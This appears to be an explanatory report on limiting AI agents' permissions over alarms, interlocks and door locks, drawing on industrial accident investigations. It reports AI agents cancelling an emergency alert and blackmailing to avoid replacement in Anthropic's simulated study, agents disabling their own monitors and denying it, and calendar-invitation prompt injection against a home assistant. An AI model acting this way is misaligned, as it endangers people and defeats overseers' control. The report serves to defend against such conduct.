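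CyberScoop reports that the six cyber security agencies recommend short-lived credentials and a verified identity for each agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners also say agents should not change their own privileges, and any authority one agent passes to another should have an expiry time and a recorded history.

A shorter lifetime reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If line 7 changes at random once every ten hours on average, the chance that it changes is about 2.5% within 15 minutes and 0.3% within two minutes. A credential may also stay valid after its approval ends. In Santos-Grueiro's design for separate services, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that stays valid until it expires, even if somebody withdraws the approval a moment later. A withdrawn approval can therefore still take effect for up to roughly the reservation's lifetime.

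If reservations expire very quickly, the system will block some legitimate actions. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, 16 workers sharing one process took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost none met a 100-millisecond limit. On cloud machines, with a separate process for each worker, more than 95% met it. It makes sense to measure the normal delay and set the limit a few times higher.

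An approval can last longer than the credential used to act on it. If a syringe switch is approved at the start of the night shift but due at 3 am, the software can check at 3 am that the patient, drug and rate are still the same, and only then issue a credential that lasts a minute. Without that check, a long-lasting approval would be much riskier.

### After a refusal

An agent that is refused without a reason has to guess what went wrong. Xu and colleagues tested agents on 100 tasks under attack. The agents safely finished 9 tasks when the software simply refused them, 37 when it gave structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason to replan. A refusal should therefore state which fact changed and any permitted alternative.

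When a detail changes after approval, the approver may not need to start again. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records which parts of an approval depend on which facts. Suppose a user approves flights for two passengers with a $100 price limit, then changes one passenger's date, and the new fare is $120. The software asks only about the extra $20 for that passenger, and the other booking stays approved. This method raised safety and task success for all three models tested on simulated airline and retail tasks.

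Asking fewer questions also makes people less likely to approve out of habit. But this approach suits decisions that can be made separately, such as two bookings. If line 7 now holds propane, the supervisor needs to reconsider the whole plan to heat it, and asking them to confirm only the new contents would encourage a quick yes.

### What the check can't see

A check at the moment of acting tests only the facts in the policy. If the policy for the steam valve covers the approval and the valve number but not the contents of the line, the pipe can burst even when every condition is met. Wrong entries are just as dangerous. When Xu and colleagues marked tools that make changes as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

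Tying an approval to every available fact would block harmless actions. Santos-Grueiro ran nine harmless cases in which something unrelated changed, such as another action's approval. Checks tied to the relevant facts allowed all nine, while checks tied to any change in the service refused them all. Similarly, if an approval for line 7 lapsed whenever anything on the site changed, it would expire before it could be used.

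The check also can't stop an action that bypasses it. A technician can open the steam valve by hand, and an agent with another account may reach the controller directly. The service that runs the check has to be the only electronic route to the valve, and a hand valve needs a physical lock.

Some facts aren't measured by any sensor. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), a US accident investigation, describes a case very similar to line 7, but without AI. A plant in Louisiana kept a spare reboiler, a large heat exchanger, on standby. Workers believed it held only nitrogen, but liquid propane had leaked in over 16 months. On 13 June 2013, a supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened the valves that let hot water into the reboiler. Closed valves cut the reboiler off from its relief valve, and about three minutes later it ruptured and exploded.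 Two people died and 167 reported injuries.

Rechecking the data before opening those valves would have found nothing, because no instrument could show what was inside. CSB says a pressure gauge could have given a warning, since propane would have raised the pressure to at least 124 pounds per square inch, compared with about 50 for the nitrogen. It also recommends more robust isolation, such as a metal plate bolted into the pipe. If an approval depends on a fact that no sensor reports, a person has to check it on site just before the action, or the action should not be available to the agent.

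### Older equipment

Physical devices rarely offer the kind of single operation that a database does. The closest common equivalent is "select before operate", used in electricity substations. In WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*, a client first selects a switch, which reserves it for that client alone, and must then operate it before a time limit runs out. The simpler "direct control" option skips the reservation and can't prevent conflicts between clients. Remote field units that use DNP3, another industrial protocol, have a similar sequence. According to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), the unit sets the time limit and can handle only one sequence at a time.

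The reservation stops a second client from moving the steam valve, but it doesn't ensure that the approval is still valid. The supervisor may have changed their mind, or a crew may be filling line 7. Substation commands also carry a "Check" setting. Inductive Automation's *system.iec61850.select*, a programming reference, warns that this setting can affect how the device's interlocks behave, so the agent should never choose its value.

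Where a device has no such features, a gateway can supply part of the protection. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes one at a working air-handling test plant in Korea. All the agent's commands go through one program, which checks that the setting is on the allowed list, that the value is in range, and that no person has changed anything recently. It also limits the size and frequency of changes. It then writes the value, reads it back and records the result. In live runs, agents brought the controlled reading into its target range 12 times out of 14. That result shows how well they controlled the plant, not whether the gateway would stop a dangerous command. The check for recent human changes is worth copying because it can catch a conflict that nobody wrote a rule for.

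For line 7, the gateway would hold the only electronic credentials for the steam valve. When the agent sends its request, the gateway would check that the approval is still valid, has not been used and covers exactly this action, and then mark it as used. It would then read the pressure in the line and the position of the fill valve, and open the steam valve only if both show that the line is empty. Afterwards it would keep monitoring the pressure and close the steam valve if the pressure rose.

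The gateway needs fresh readings. The server at Joo and Kim's plant logs each point about every 15 seconds, so a gateway that used a log like this could be acting on a reading 15 seconds old. If the line changes once every ten hours, the chance that it has changed since the reading is about 1 in 2,400. If the gateway reads the sensors directly, one second before acting, the chance is 1 in 36,000. With the original half-hour wait, it was about 1 in 20.

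The plant can close most of the remaining gap by keeping line 7 from filling after the gateway checks it. The gateway would close the fill valve, block any command to open it, read the pressure, and only then open the steam valve, much as a program locks a database record before checking it. This works only if line 7 has no other way to fill, and the propane at Geismar may have leaked in through closed valves. A line that heat could burst therefore still needs a relief valve that nothing can cut off.

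## Silencing alarms and bypassing interlocks

If the gateway on line 7 fails, the plant depends on somebody hearing an alarm. An agent with access to the alarm system could silence that alarm with one tool call, and an agent that can bypass an interlock could remove the protection that works even if nobody hears the alarm. Neither call does harm when it runs, so both are easy to approve and then forget.

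### What "turning off an alarm" can mean

Two closely related standards, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and the international IEC 62682, cover alarms in process plants. They treat an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that an operator must respond to in time. Operators and engineers can quiet an alarm in five ways.

| Action | What changes | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
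| Acknowledge | The operator confirms having seen the alarm | The condition clears |
| Silence | The sound stops, but the alarm stays on the display | The next alarm sounds as usual |
| Shelve | The alarm stops alerting the operator for a set time | A timer |
| Suppress by design | Software hides the alarm when it means nothing, such as "low flow" on a pump that is off | The pump starts |
| Disable (take out of service) | The alarm stops alerting anyone, usually for repairs | Somebody puts it back |

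Acknowledging and silencing are part of an operator's normal work, because the alarm stays visible. Shelving needs more control. The system has to limit how long it lasts, list all shelved alarms and record each use, and the site sets a policy on who may shelve which alarms. Engineers justify and test the logic for suppression by design beforehand, so nobody has to decide during a busy shift. Disabling an alarm requires authorization, a written record and, where the hazard justifies it, a temporary substitute such as another alarm or regular manual readings. Disabling is the easiest to forget because no timer ends it.

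IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, is stricter about bypasses because a bypass removes an automatic action, not just a warning. A key or password must prevent unauthorized use, and operators must be able to see that a bypass is active. The designers set a maximum duration in advance. The plant may keep running during the bypass only if substitute measures reduce the risk enough, and staff log every bypass. A person usually ends the bypass, so the return to normal depends on how reliable the procedure is.

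Letting an agent even acknowledge an alarm can be risky. Many systems call a second person if nobody acknowledges an alarm within a few minutes. If an agent acknowledges it, that call never goes out, and the record makes it look as if a person has seen the problem. An agent should be able to read alarms and comment on them, but only people should acknowledge them.

### An override that everyone thought was safe

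Sterigenics sterilizes medical products in Ontario, California, by filling a sealed steel chamber with ethylene oxide, a highly explosive gas. At the end of a cycle, a pump removes part of the gas, and repeated "gas washes" with nitrogen or air flush out most of the rest. Opening the door then starts a fan system that carries the last traces to a burner with an open flame.

On 19 August 2004, two technicians were testing a chamber after a fault in its gas supply. Their final test used 125 pounds of gas and no products. Eager to return the chamber to service, they asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the washes. The control software required a manager's password for that. The supervisor, who had one, agreed and gave it to a technician. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), about 50 pounds of gas were still in the chamber when the technician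 opened the door. The gas reached the burner, the flame travelled back through the duct, and the chamber exploded. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. Nobody happened to be working near the chambers.

The first evacuation removes only about 60% of the gas, which leaves about 50 of the 125 pounds in the chamber. The supervisor and technicians believed that the washes only removed gas that products had absorbed, so they thought an empty chamber didn't need them. Investigators interviewed ten employees and found that only managers and senior engineers understood how much gas the first evacuation leaves behind. A 1997 training session had covered the 60% figure, but the supervisor joined later.

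Someone with the authority to approve the override considered the request and approved it. A second approver from the same shift would probably have agreed, since the other employees shared the mistake. The door's interlocks depended on chamber pressure and an inflated gasket, neither of which shows how much gas is present, and the password could override both. A gas sensor that kept the door locked above a safe concentration, and that no password could override, would have prevented the explosion regardless of what the employees believed. Investigators estimated the concentration at 18%, about six times the level at which the gas can ignite.

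The company's own hazard review had recommended a gas monitor and alarm in 1996 to protect the burner. Managers later told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that they hadn't acted on the recommendation because accurate and safe monitoring technology did not exist. If that was true, the company had a reason to make the washes impossible to skip.

### A bypass at the wrong reactor

At Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, operators made PVC from vinyl chloride, a flammable gas, in rows of similar reactors. An interlock kept each reactor's bottom valve closed whenever the pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch.

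On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning reactor D306 and went to the lower floor to drain it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) concludes that the operator probably went by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was full and at about 70 psi, so its valve would not open. The operator probably thought the valve was faulty, and used an emergency air hose to force it open. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded. The operator was one of five people killed, so nobody can confirm this reasoning.

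Plant rules required a supervisor to authorize the use of the hose but not to be present. The shift supervisor said nobody had asked. Checking would also have taken effort because the pressure readings were upstairs, operators on the lower floor didn't normally carry radios, and the new owner had abolished the group leaders who used to help with such problems. No signal showed that the hose was in use, so colleagues probably took the leak for an equipment failure, and some stayed for up to five minutes trying to control it.

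A 1992 hazard review had recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the hose require a supervisor's key, but the plant's owner at the time adopted neither measure. Two months before the explosion, another operator used the hose without permission and emptied a working reactor by mistake. Managers retrained the operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a new design, but they were still discussing the design when D310 exploded.

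A supervisor who held the only key and went to the valve to compare its number and pressure with the request would very likely have stopped the operator. A key alone may not be enough, because two keys are useful only if the second person checks something that the first might have got wrong. By May 2005, Formosa's plant in Delaware City had two locks on each bottom valve, with the keys held by different people, but the control room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room. The cleaning operator then went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and emptied it, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

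An agent could easily make the Illiopolis mistake, because a valve that won't open looks like a fault to fix. When an interlock blocks a command, the agent should have to stop and report which device blocked it and what that device's sensors show. The gateway should also block other commands that would have the same effect, as it should when a person refuses a command.

### Alarms set not to wake people

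On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. Michael Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, later testified that the general alarm had been "inhibited" (Los Angeles Times, *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says*, 2010). The control panel would show a problem, but no alarm would sound across the rig. Williams had discovered this about a year before the explosion and learned that managers, from the head of the installation down, did not want false alarms waking people at 3 am. He complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

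The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) gives a narrower account. It describes a system in which a gas detector set off alarms at control stations, where somebody then had to sound the general alarm by hand. Citing Williams, it says the crew routinely inhibited certain detectors, which then reported gas to the panel without sounding an alarm. The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed the testimony. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* quotes an inspection from that April, which found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced. The Coast Guard investigators concluded only that a number of detectors "may have been" bypassed or out of order.

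The inhibited detectors may not have made much difference that night, because several gas alarms did reach the bridge. Procedure called for the general alarm once two detectors had gone off, but the crew failed to sound it. Nobody shut down the engines either, although gas entering their air intakes could ignite. The officer on watch had the controls for both but had no training in when to shut down the engines and knew of no procedure that required it. The general alarm lacked an automatic trigger, such as one that would sound it if two detectors went off and nobody on the bridge responded within a minute.

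It is less clear that the engines should have stopped automatically. They powered the thrusters that kept the rig above the well, and the U.S. Coast Guard acknowledges that a rig drifting out of position could have damaged its connection to the well.

The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown in the drill shack, a work station on the drill floor. Air pressure kept gas out of a control panel there, and the panel cut its own power if the pressure dropped. Opening the panel's doors triggered the shutdown, so the crew left it bypassed. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same. Investigators couldn't establish whether this panel ignited the gas. A time limit on the bypass would have exposed the problem with the doors. After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's other plants began re-evaluating every bypass every 24 hours.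 On the rig, that rule would have required more than 1,800 renewals in five years, which would probably have led somebody to redesign the doors.

### Why a ban would also cause harm

People had sensible reasons for creating these overrides, even though forbidding them all would be simpler. At Illiopolis, operators needed the air hose if a reaction ran out of control. To relieve the pressure, they were supposed to connect the reactor to an empty one, which meant opening the bottom valve at exactly the pressures where the interlock held it closed. Removing the hose without providing another way to open the valve would have replaced one danger with another.

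Operators also need a way to deal with too many alarms. ISA-18.2 gives these benchmarks for one operator:

| Measure | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Very likely to be acceptable | About 1 alarm every 10 minutes on average (150 a day) |
| Most that an operator can manage | About 2 every 10 minutes (300 a day) |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 in 10 minutes, for less than 1% of the time |
| Alarms that stay on for over a day | Fewer than 5, with a plan to fix them |

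A single faulty sensor that sounds every two minutes produces five alarms in ten minutes, more than twice the manageable rate. Shelving it for two hours removes 60 alarms and makes a real one easier to notice. If the plant forbids shelving, operators will probably start dismissing alarms without reading them, as reviewers do with permission prompts and clinicians with drug alerts. The sensor still needs fixing, so it would make sense to order a repair automatically after, say, the third shelving in a week.

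Bypasses are also necessary for testing. In the tank example, the safety system's chance of failing on demand was 0.005 with a yearly test and 0.02 with a test every four years. Suppose testing the system while the plant is running requires bypassing it for eight hours. The system gives no protection during those hours, which raises the chance of failure with yearly testing by 8 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.0009, to 0.0059. If the plant forbids bypasses and can test only during a shutdown every four years, the chance is 0.02, more than three times as high.

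The advantage disappears if somebody forgets to end the bypass. About 131 hours of bypass a year, or five and a half days, brings the chance of failure back up to 0.02. Beyond that, the plant would have been safer without the extra tests. This assumes that nobody provides substitute protection during the bypass.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites industry guidance that a site should check whether the bypass method is appropriate, monitor the process throughout, set a time limit, and tell everyone affected. Another handbook it cites adds a physical control such as a keyed switch. The Board recommends neither banning bypasses nor trusting procedures, and its investigators concluded that an interlock with an easy, untraceable bypass would not count as an independent protection layer.

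### An agent that could cancel an emergency alert

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes a simulated experiment in which an agent could cancel an alert and let someone die. The agent managed email at a fictional company and had the goal of serving American interests. It learned from the messages that an executive with different aims was about to replace it with another model. The executive then became trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels, which triggered an automatic alert to the emergency services.

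The agent could cancel such alerts, a power meant for drills and false alarms. Its instructions allowed this only if it was certain the alert was false, and warned that cancelling one could affect the safety of people in the building. Each model ran the scenario 100 times.

| Model | Cancelled the alert |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% |
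| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 0% |

These rates can't predict how often an agent would cancel a real alert. Anthropic calls the scenario "extremely contrived". Its researchers refined their scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, closed off the harmless options and placed the important facts close together, which may have steered the models towards using them. The models are also at least a year and a half old, and the sandbox tests described earlier suggest that newer ones may behave very differently.

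The models may have recognized that they were being tested. In a related scenario where the model could blackmail the executive, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. A model's stated beliefs may not match what drives its behaviour, but this result doesn't support the idea that models misbehave only when they recognize a test.

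In the blackmail scenario, adding direct instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal affairs lowered Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still too high to rely on such instructions alone. Anthropic doesn't report the same comparison for the emergency alert scenario.

The researchers excluded any model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts in a version where it had no reason to want the executive dead, which they took as a sign that it had misunderstood. That was reasonable for studying motive, but for anyone responsible for a building, a model that cancels a genuine alert through confusion is just as dangerous as one that does it on purpose.

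The permission was badly designed, whatever the model's motive. It let the agent decide whether an alert was false and then cancel it, even though the agent had an interest in the answer. If the agent had been limited to reporting its doubts to the emergency dispatcher, none of the models could have cancelled the alert in this way.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases of agents disabling security alerts or monitoring during internal programming work, without researchers trying to provoke it. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts on 3 October while repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying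 code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider these incidents its most severe. The company says it has no satisfying explanation yet, and it hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to avoid oversight.

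The first explanation is plausible for the security alerts. "Don't send messages" is an ordinary request, and an agent might interpret it to include automatic alerts the user didn't have in mind. The explanation fits the false denial less well, though an agent can also be wrong about what it has done. Two cases aren't enough to settle the question or show how often this happens.

An agent that can't change its monitoring can't weaken it, whether out of eagerness, to evade oversight or by mistake, so whoever sets its permissions doesn't need to know which of these to expect. No user instruction should count as permission to change monitoring, since the user may not realize that the instruction affects an alarm. Staff should find out whether monitoring is still on by checking the monitor itself, not by asking the agent.

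### A permission to silence one alarm

Some requests to silence an alarm are reasonable, and an agent can help by preparing them. Suppose foam keeps touching the level sensor on tank 3 and sets off the high-level alarm every two minutes. The agent notices the pattern and asks for a short silence, on these terms:

| Term | What the permission allows |
|---|---|
| Alarm | High level on tank 3, and no other |
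| Effect | The sound stops, but the alarm stays on the display and the automatic shutdown still works |
| Reason | Foam on the sensor; a separate gauge shows the tank steady at 62% |
| Length | 15 minutes, at most twice in a 12-hour shift |
| Substitute watch | M. Ortiz reads the separate gauge every five minutes and enters each reading |
| Approver | The shift supervisor, who can't also be the person on watch |
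| Return | The alarm system's own timer turns the sound back on |
| Early return | Ortiz misses a reading, the gauge goes above 70%, or another alarm sounds on tank 3 |
| Record | The agent's name, the approver, the reason, the readings and the time the sound returned |

The separate gauge is there because everyone at Sterigenics agreed on an explanation without measuring anything. The gateway should read the gauge directly before showing the request to the supervisor, and refuse the request if the gauge is out of order or also shows a high level. Ortiz has to accept the watch before the silence begins, because naming someone on a form doesn't ensure that anyone is at the gauge.

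The timer has to run in the alarm system. If the agent had to restore the sound, the alarm could stay silent because the agent crashed or lost the task from its memory, as apparently happened to the instruction in Yue's inbox. The agent can't extend the silence. It can ask for a second one, but the supervisor then sees that the first didn't solve the problem. The two-per-shift limit applies to all agents together, so a second agent can't restart the count.

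A rough calculation with invented figures suggests how much these terms matter. Suppose a real overfill begins about once every 1,000 hours. The chance that one begins during a 15-minute silence is 1 in 4,000. If Ortiz would miss it one time in ten, the chance of an unnoticed overfill is 1 in 40,000. If the silence lasted the whole 12-hour shift with nobody on watch, the chance would be about 1 in 83. The calculation leaves out the possibility that an overfill has already begun, which is why the gauge has to show no overfill before anyone approves the request.

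The agent may never silence, shelve or disable an alarm that monitors it, and nobody can approve such a request through the agent. These alarms include alerts about the gateway and about the agent's commands, credentials and logs. The simplest way to enforce the rule is to give the agent a short list of alarms it may ask about and refuse requests about any others, so that a new monitoring alert is protected as soon as it is installed.

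An alarm can be a check on the agent even if it isn't labeled as one. For example, if the agent controls the feed to tank 3, the tank's high-level alarm is also a check on the agent's work. The gateway should therefore refuse any command from the agent that could raise the level in tank 3 while the alarm is silenced, and for a few minutes after the sound is restored. Otherwise, the agent could silence the alarm with one approved call and overfill the tank with another.

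An agent that can start work without the monitor can avoid even protected alerts, so the gateway should issue credentials only while the monitor confirms that it is receiving the agent's records. If confirmations normally arrive every ten seconds and three in a row are missing, the gateway should revoke the agent's credentials, alert a person and return the equipment to conventional control. An agent that switched off its monitor would lose access to the plant within about half a minute.

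## Locking and unlocking doors

When an agent is unsure whether to lock or unlock a door, neither choice is reliably safer, whereas leaving an alarm on nearly always is. Unlocking a door can let in an intruder or let out a prisoner, and locking it can trap people in a fire.

On 17 October 2003, a fire broke out on the 12th floor of the Cook County Administration Building in Chicago. A firefighter at the 12th floor told people coming down the southeast stairway to go back up. They tried to leave the stairs on the floors above, but the doors had locked behind them. Some escaped because one person found the 27th-floor door unlatched. Thirteen others did not get out, and six of them died. James Lee Witt Associates' *Cook County Administration Building Fire Review*, an independent review for the state's governor, names the locked doors as one of four factors that contributed directly to the deaths,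 and says that fixing any one of the four would have prevented the deaths. Of the building's occupants surveyed by the reviewers, 48% had not known that the stair doors would lock behind them.

The stair doors were locked for security, according to Security Magazine's *Lessons from a High Rise Fire* (2004). The aim was reasonable, since anyone who reaches the stairs can enter the offices through an unlocked door. The fire started at about 5 pm on a Friday, and an agent told to secure the building for the weekend might well have locked the same doors at that time.

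### What a lock does when the power fails

A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. The terms usually apply only to the outside of the door. On most doors with either type, anyone inside can leave by turning the handle. For this reason, *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022), from the door hardware and building code website iDigHardware, calls it a misconception that every exit door must be fail-safe.

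| Door | Usual type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside door of an office | Fail-secure | A power cut doesn't let strangers in, and the inside handle still works |
| Laboratory with hazardous material | Fail-secure | The material has to stay protected, though people must still be able to get out |
| Door from a stairway back into the building | Fail-safe on the stair side | People may need to escape smoke in the stairway |
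| Door with a lock that can stop people leaving | Fail-safe | A power cut must not trap anyone |

The laboratory row follows *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), the US National Institutes of Health's guidance for research buildings. Some high-security doors are exceptions to the last row.

A stair door also has to hold back fire and smoke, so in an emergency it must unlock but stay latched. The latch keeps it shut until somebody turns the handle. Some electric hardware can hold a latch open for hours. An agent that did this to help porters would remove a fire barrier, unless the fire alarm could make the door latch again.

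### What building codes already require

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires that employees be able to open a workplace exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge. The door can't have any device or alarm that could restrict escape if the device or alarm failed. An employer may lock people in only in mental, penal or correctional facilities, and only if supervisors are continuously on duty and there is a plan for getting everyone out. A software agent probably wouldn't count as a supervisor on duty, since it can't go to a door and unlock it by hand.

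Some doors are allowed to delay people briefly, for example to deter shoplifters. iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026) compares the rules in the two main families of American model codes, which cities and states adopt with changes. Pushing on the door for up to three seconds must start a timer and sound an alarm. The door must unlock after 15 seconds, or 30 if the local authority agrees, and stay unlocked until somebody rearms it by hand. If the sprinklers or fire detectors activate, or the power fails, it must open without delay.

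New York City's *Delayed egress locking systems* and the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Section 1010 Doors, Gates and Turnstiles (Fire Code)* (2020) both call the countdown that unlocks a delayed egress door an "irreversible process". Irreversibility protects people because neither a guard nor a program may cancel their exit once they have pushed the door.

Hospitals can also lock doors from the inside on units where patients need containment, such as memory care, maternity and children's wards. A second iDigHardware *Decoded* article (2026) lists the conditions in the 2024 model codes. The doors must unlock when the sprinklers or smoke detectors activate or the power fails. A switch at the nursing station or another approved place must cut power to the lock directly, and all clinical staff must be able to unlock the doors. Psychiatric and cognitive treatment areas may omit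 the automatic releases and the switch, so patients there depend on staff to let them out.

Fire codes don't keep exits usable if nobody checks the doors. After a fire killed 40 people at a bar in Crans-Montana, Switzerland, on New Year's Eve, a manager reportedly told prosecutors that a service door had been locked. Bloomberg's *Door of Swiss Bar Where 40 Died in Fire Was Locked* (2026) attributes this to the broadcaster RTS, so it isn't an official finding. However, the mayor acknowledged that nobody had inspected the bar for fire safety since 2019. An agent with no control over the locks would be well suited to checking exits. It could read the door sensors every evening and tell a person about any exit that won't open.

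### Keeping the agent away from the release

These rules amount to permissions built into hardware. Anyone may leave through an ordinary exit at once, or through a delayed exit 15 seconds after pushing it, without approval. An agent must be unable to change this, whether by lengthening the delay, disconnecting a lock from the fire alarm or rearming a door after someone has used it. The codes require doors to be rearmed by hand, which gives security staff a chance to find out why somebody pushed the door, and they would lose that chance if an agent could rearm it remotely.

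A door's emergency release is most reliable when it doesn't depend on the software that the agent commands. For doors that a motion sensor unlocks, New York City requires a nearby exit button that interrupts power to the lock "independent of other electronics" and leaves the door unlocked for at least 30 seconds. If the fire alarm could unlock doors only through the access-control server, one crash or bad command could disable both the normal controls and the emergency release. Building staff can test for this by having the agent order every door locked, setting off a test alarm, and trying each door that should open.

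An agent that isn't allowed to unlock a fail-safe door might still be able to trigger its emergency release by switching off the circuit that powers it or raising a fire alarm. The model codes don't require manual alarm boxes to release locked doors in lift lobbies, presumably because anyone could pull one to get through. A limit on unlocking therefore has to cover the power supply and the fire alarm as well as the lock.

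### The Miami jail doors

In 2013 the Turner Guilford Knight Correctional Center in Miami was getting new computerized door controls as part of a $1.4 million security upgrade. The control panel had a "group release" button that opened all the cells in a wing. According to the Miami Herald's *Video shows security breach, inmate attack at Miami-Dade jail*, the button was meant to speed up head counts in ordinary dormitory wings. The jail had no use for it in the maximum-security wing, where prisoners had single cells and weren't allowed to mix.

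On 20 May all the doors in that wing opened, but no fights followed. The officers on duty insisted that nobody had pressed the button. Technicians then added a confirmation prompt that officers had to answer after pressing the button before the doors would open.

The cell doors opened again on the night of 13 June. AP's *Security breach investigated at Miami-Dade jail* reports that 48 doors were open for less than five minutes. In that time, four prisoners attacked a fifth, who jumped from the second-floor tier and broke an ankle and a vertebra. Officers again said that nobody had pressed the button, and that the panel's lighting had gone out at the moment of the malfunction. The system's records listed the cause as "operator" error.

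The surveillance video made some people suspect that the prisoners had known the doors would open. The corrections director called it suspicious and said the department was investigating whether any officers were involved. That August, the department said in a statement carried by CBS News' *Security Breach At Dade Jail Blamed On "Human Error"* that criminal and internal investigations were still open. Public accounts from that time don't establish whether somebody opened the doors on purpose or by mistake, or whether the system failed.

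The added prompt was a poor remedy under most of these explanations. It could catch an accidental touch, but someone acting deliberately would confirm, and a software fault might bypass the prompt. Removing the button from that wing's panel after 20 May would have prevented both accidental and deliberate presses at no loss to the jail, though a fault deeper in the system could still have opened the doors.

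The log was also little help, because "operator error" is a conclusion and the investigators needed the underlying facts, such as which account was logged in, whether the panel registered one touch or two, and what command reached the doors. If an agent had also been able to send commands under an officer's account, the log would have been even harder to interpret.

A jail in Montgomery County, Maryland, had the same problem as Miami's that spring. The Washington Times (2013) reported that a computer malfunction had unlocked more than 500 cell doors at once, shortly after midnight on a Saturday in April. Staff needed an hour to fix the problem, and about 20 extra police cars formed a perimeter. Nobody tried to escape. The same locks had disengaged four days earlier.

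### One command, many doors

The harm from a group command can grow faster than the number of doors it opens. If one cell opens by mistake in a wing of 48 single cells, that prisoner can't meet another in the open. If all 48 open, 48 × 47 ÷ 2 = 1,128 pairs of prisoners could meet, and any one of those meetings could lead to an attack. Relocking also takes longer, because officers must first return each prisoner to the right cell.

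The name of a door group doesn't always show which doors are in it. Suppose a supervisor approves "unlock ground-floor doors" for a delivery, unaware that somebody has added the drug storeroom to that group. The approval should list the doors, and the gateway should refuse the command if the group has changed since the approval.

The door controllers need to limit how many doors an agent can have unlocked at once. Removing the agent's group commands isn't enough, because it can still send 48 single commands in a few seconds. A sensible starting limit is one door, with the next available only after a sensor shows that the first is shut and locked.

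Many doors still need a way to be opened in a fire. New York City's code lets correctional facilities lock exit doors only if staff can unlock them manually and at least one of these can also release them: the sprinklers, a manual fire alarm box or a signal from a constantly attended post. The people at the post should keep control of that signal, and it should run on a circuit the agent can't reach.

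### Smart locks and spoken PINs

Makers of home assistants have generally treated unlocking as riskier than locking. Amazon's Alexa could lock many doors before it could unlock them, and Consumer Reports described the unlocking feature as off by default and requiring a spoken PIN each time. Voice unlocking still usually requires a PIN. The lock maker Solity (2026) tells customers to create a four-digit PIN before unlocking by voice, and Nuki, another lock maker, says Alexa will always ask for a security code before it unlocks. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* also requires a PIN or one-time password for unlocking cars.

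Locking usually needs no code, although Wyze describes its PIN for Google Home as a safeguard against both unintended locking and unlocking. Requiring a code only for unlocking makes sense in a house where the inside handle always works, since a mistaken "lock" command at worst leaves someone outside, but it wouldn't make sense for the stair doors in Chicago.

Google's move to its Gemini models has disrupted this arrangement. In August 2025, someone replying in the support-forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* advised a user to switch back to the older Google Assistant. In 2026, Nuki still warned on its help page that Google Home didn't support locking or unlocking by voice, because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation on actions that need a PIN. Blocking the action is better than dropping the PIN, but it can lead users to look for workarounds. One user in the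 thread had gone back to the old assistant on both phone and watch, and people who want a feature badly enough may find a less careful way to get it.

A PIN for unlocking a door protects against hostile instructions only if the agent doesn't know it. In 2025, researchers showed that hostile text in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a home. An attacker could use such text to tell an agent to unlock the door, but couldn't include a PIN that only the user knows. But if the agent has kept the PIN from an earlier conversation, it could enter the PIN itself. An agent could also guess a four-digit PIN by trying all 10,000 possibilities, which would take under three hours at one try a second, so the lock's service has to stop accepting attempts after a few failures. For an agent that remembers past conversations, approval on the user's phone is safer than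 a PIN spoken into the conversation.

Automations can also operate a lock. Schlage says that an Alexa routine can include locking and unlocking. In May 2026, Google added automations that start when a camera sees an event the user has described in ordinary words, such as "Kids walk up to door" (Google, 2026). If a system let someone connect that trigger to a lock, it could misread an image and unlock the door without anyone asking. Whoever sets the permissions should check that every way of operating the lock requires the same approval.

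### Permissions for one building

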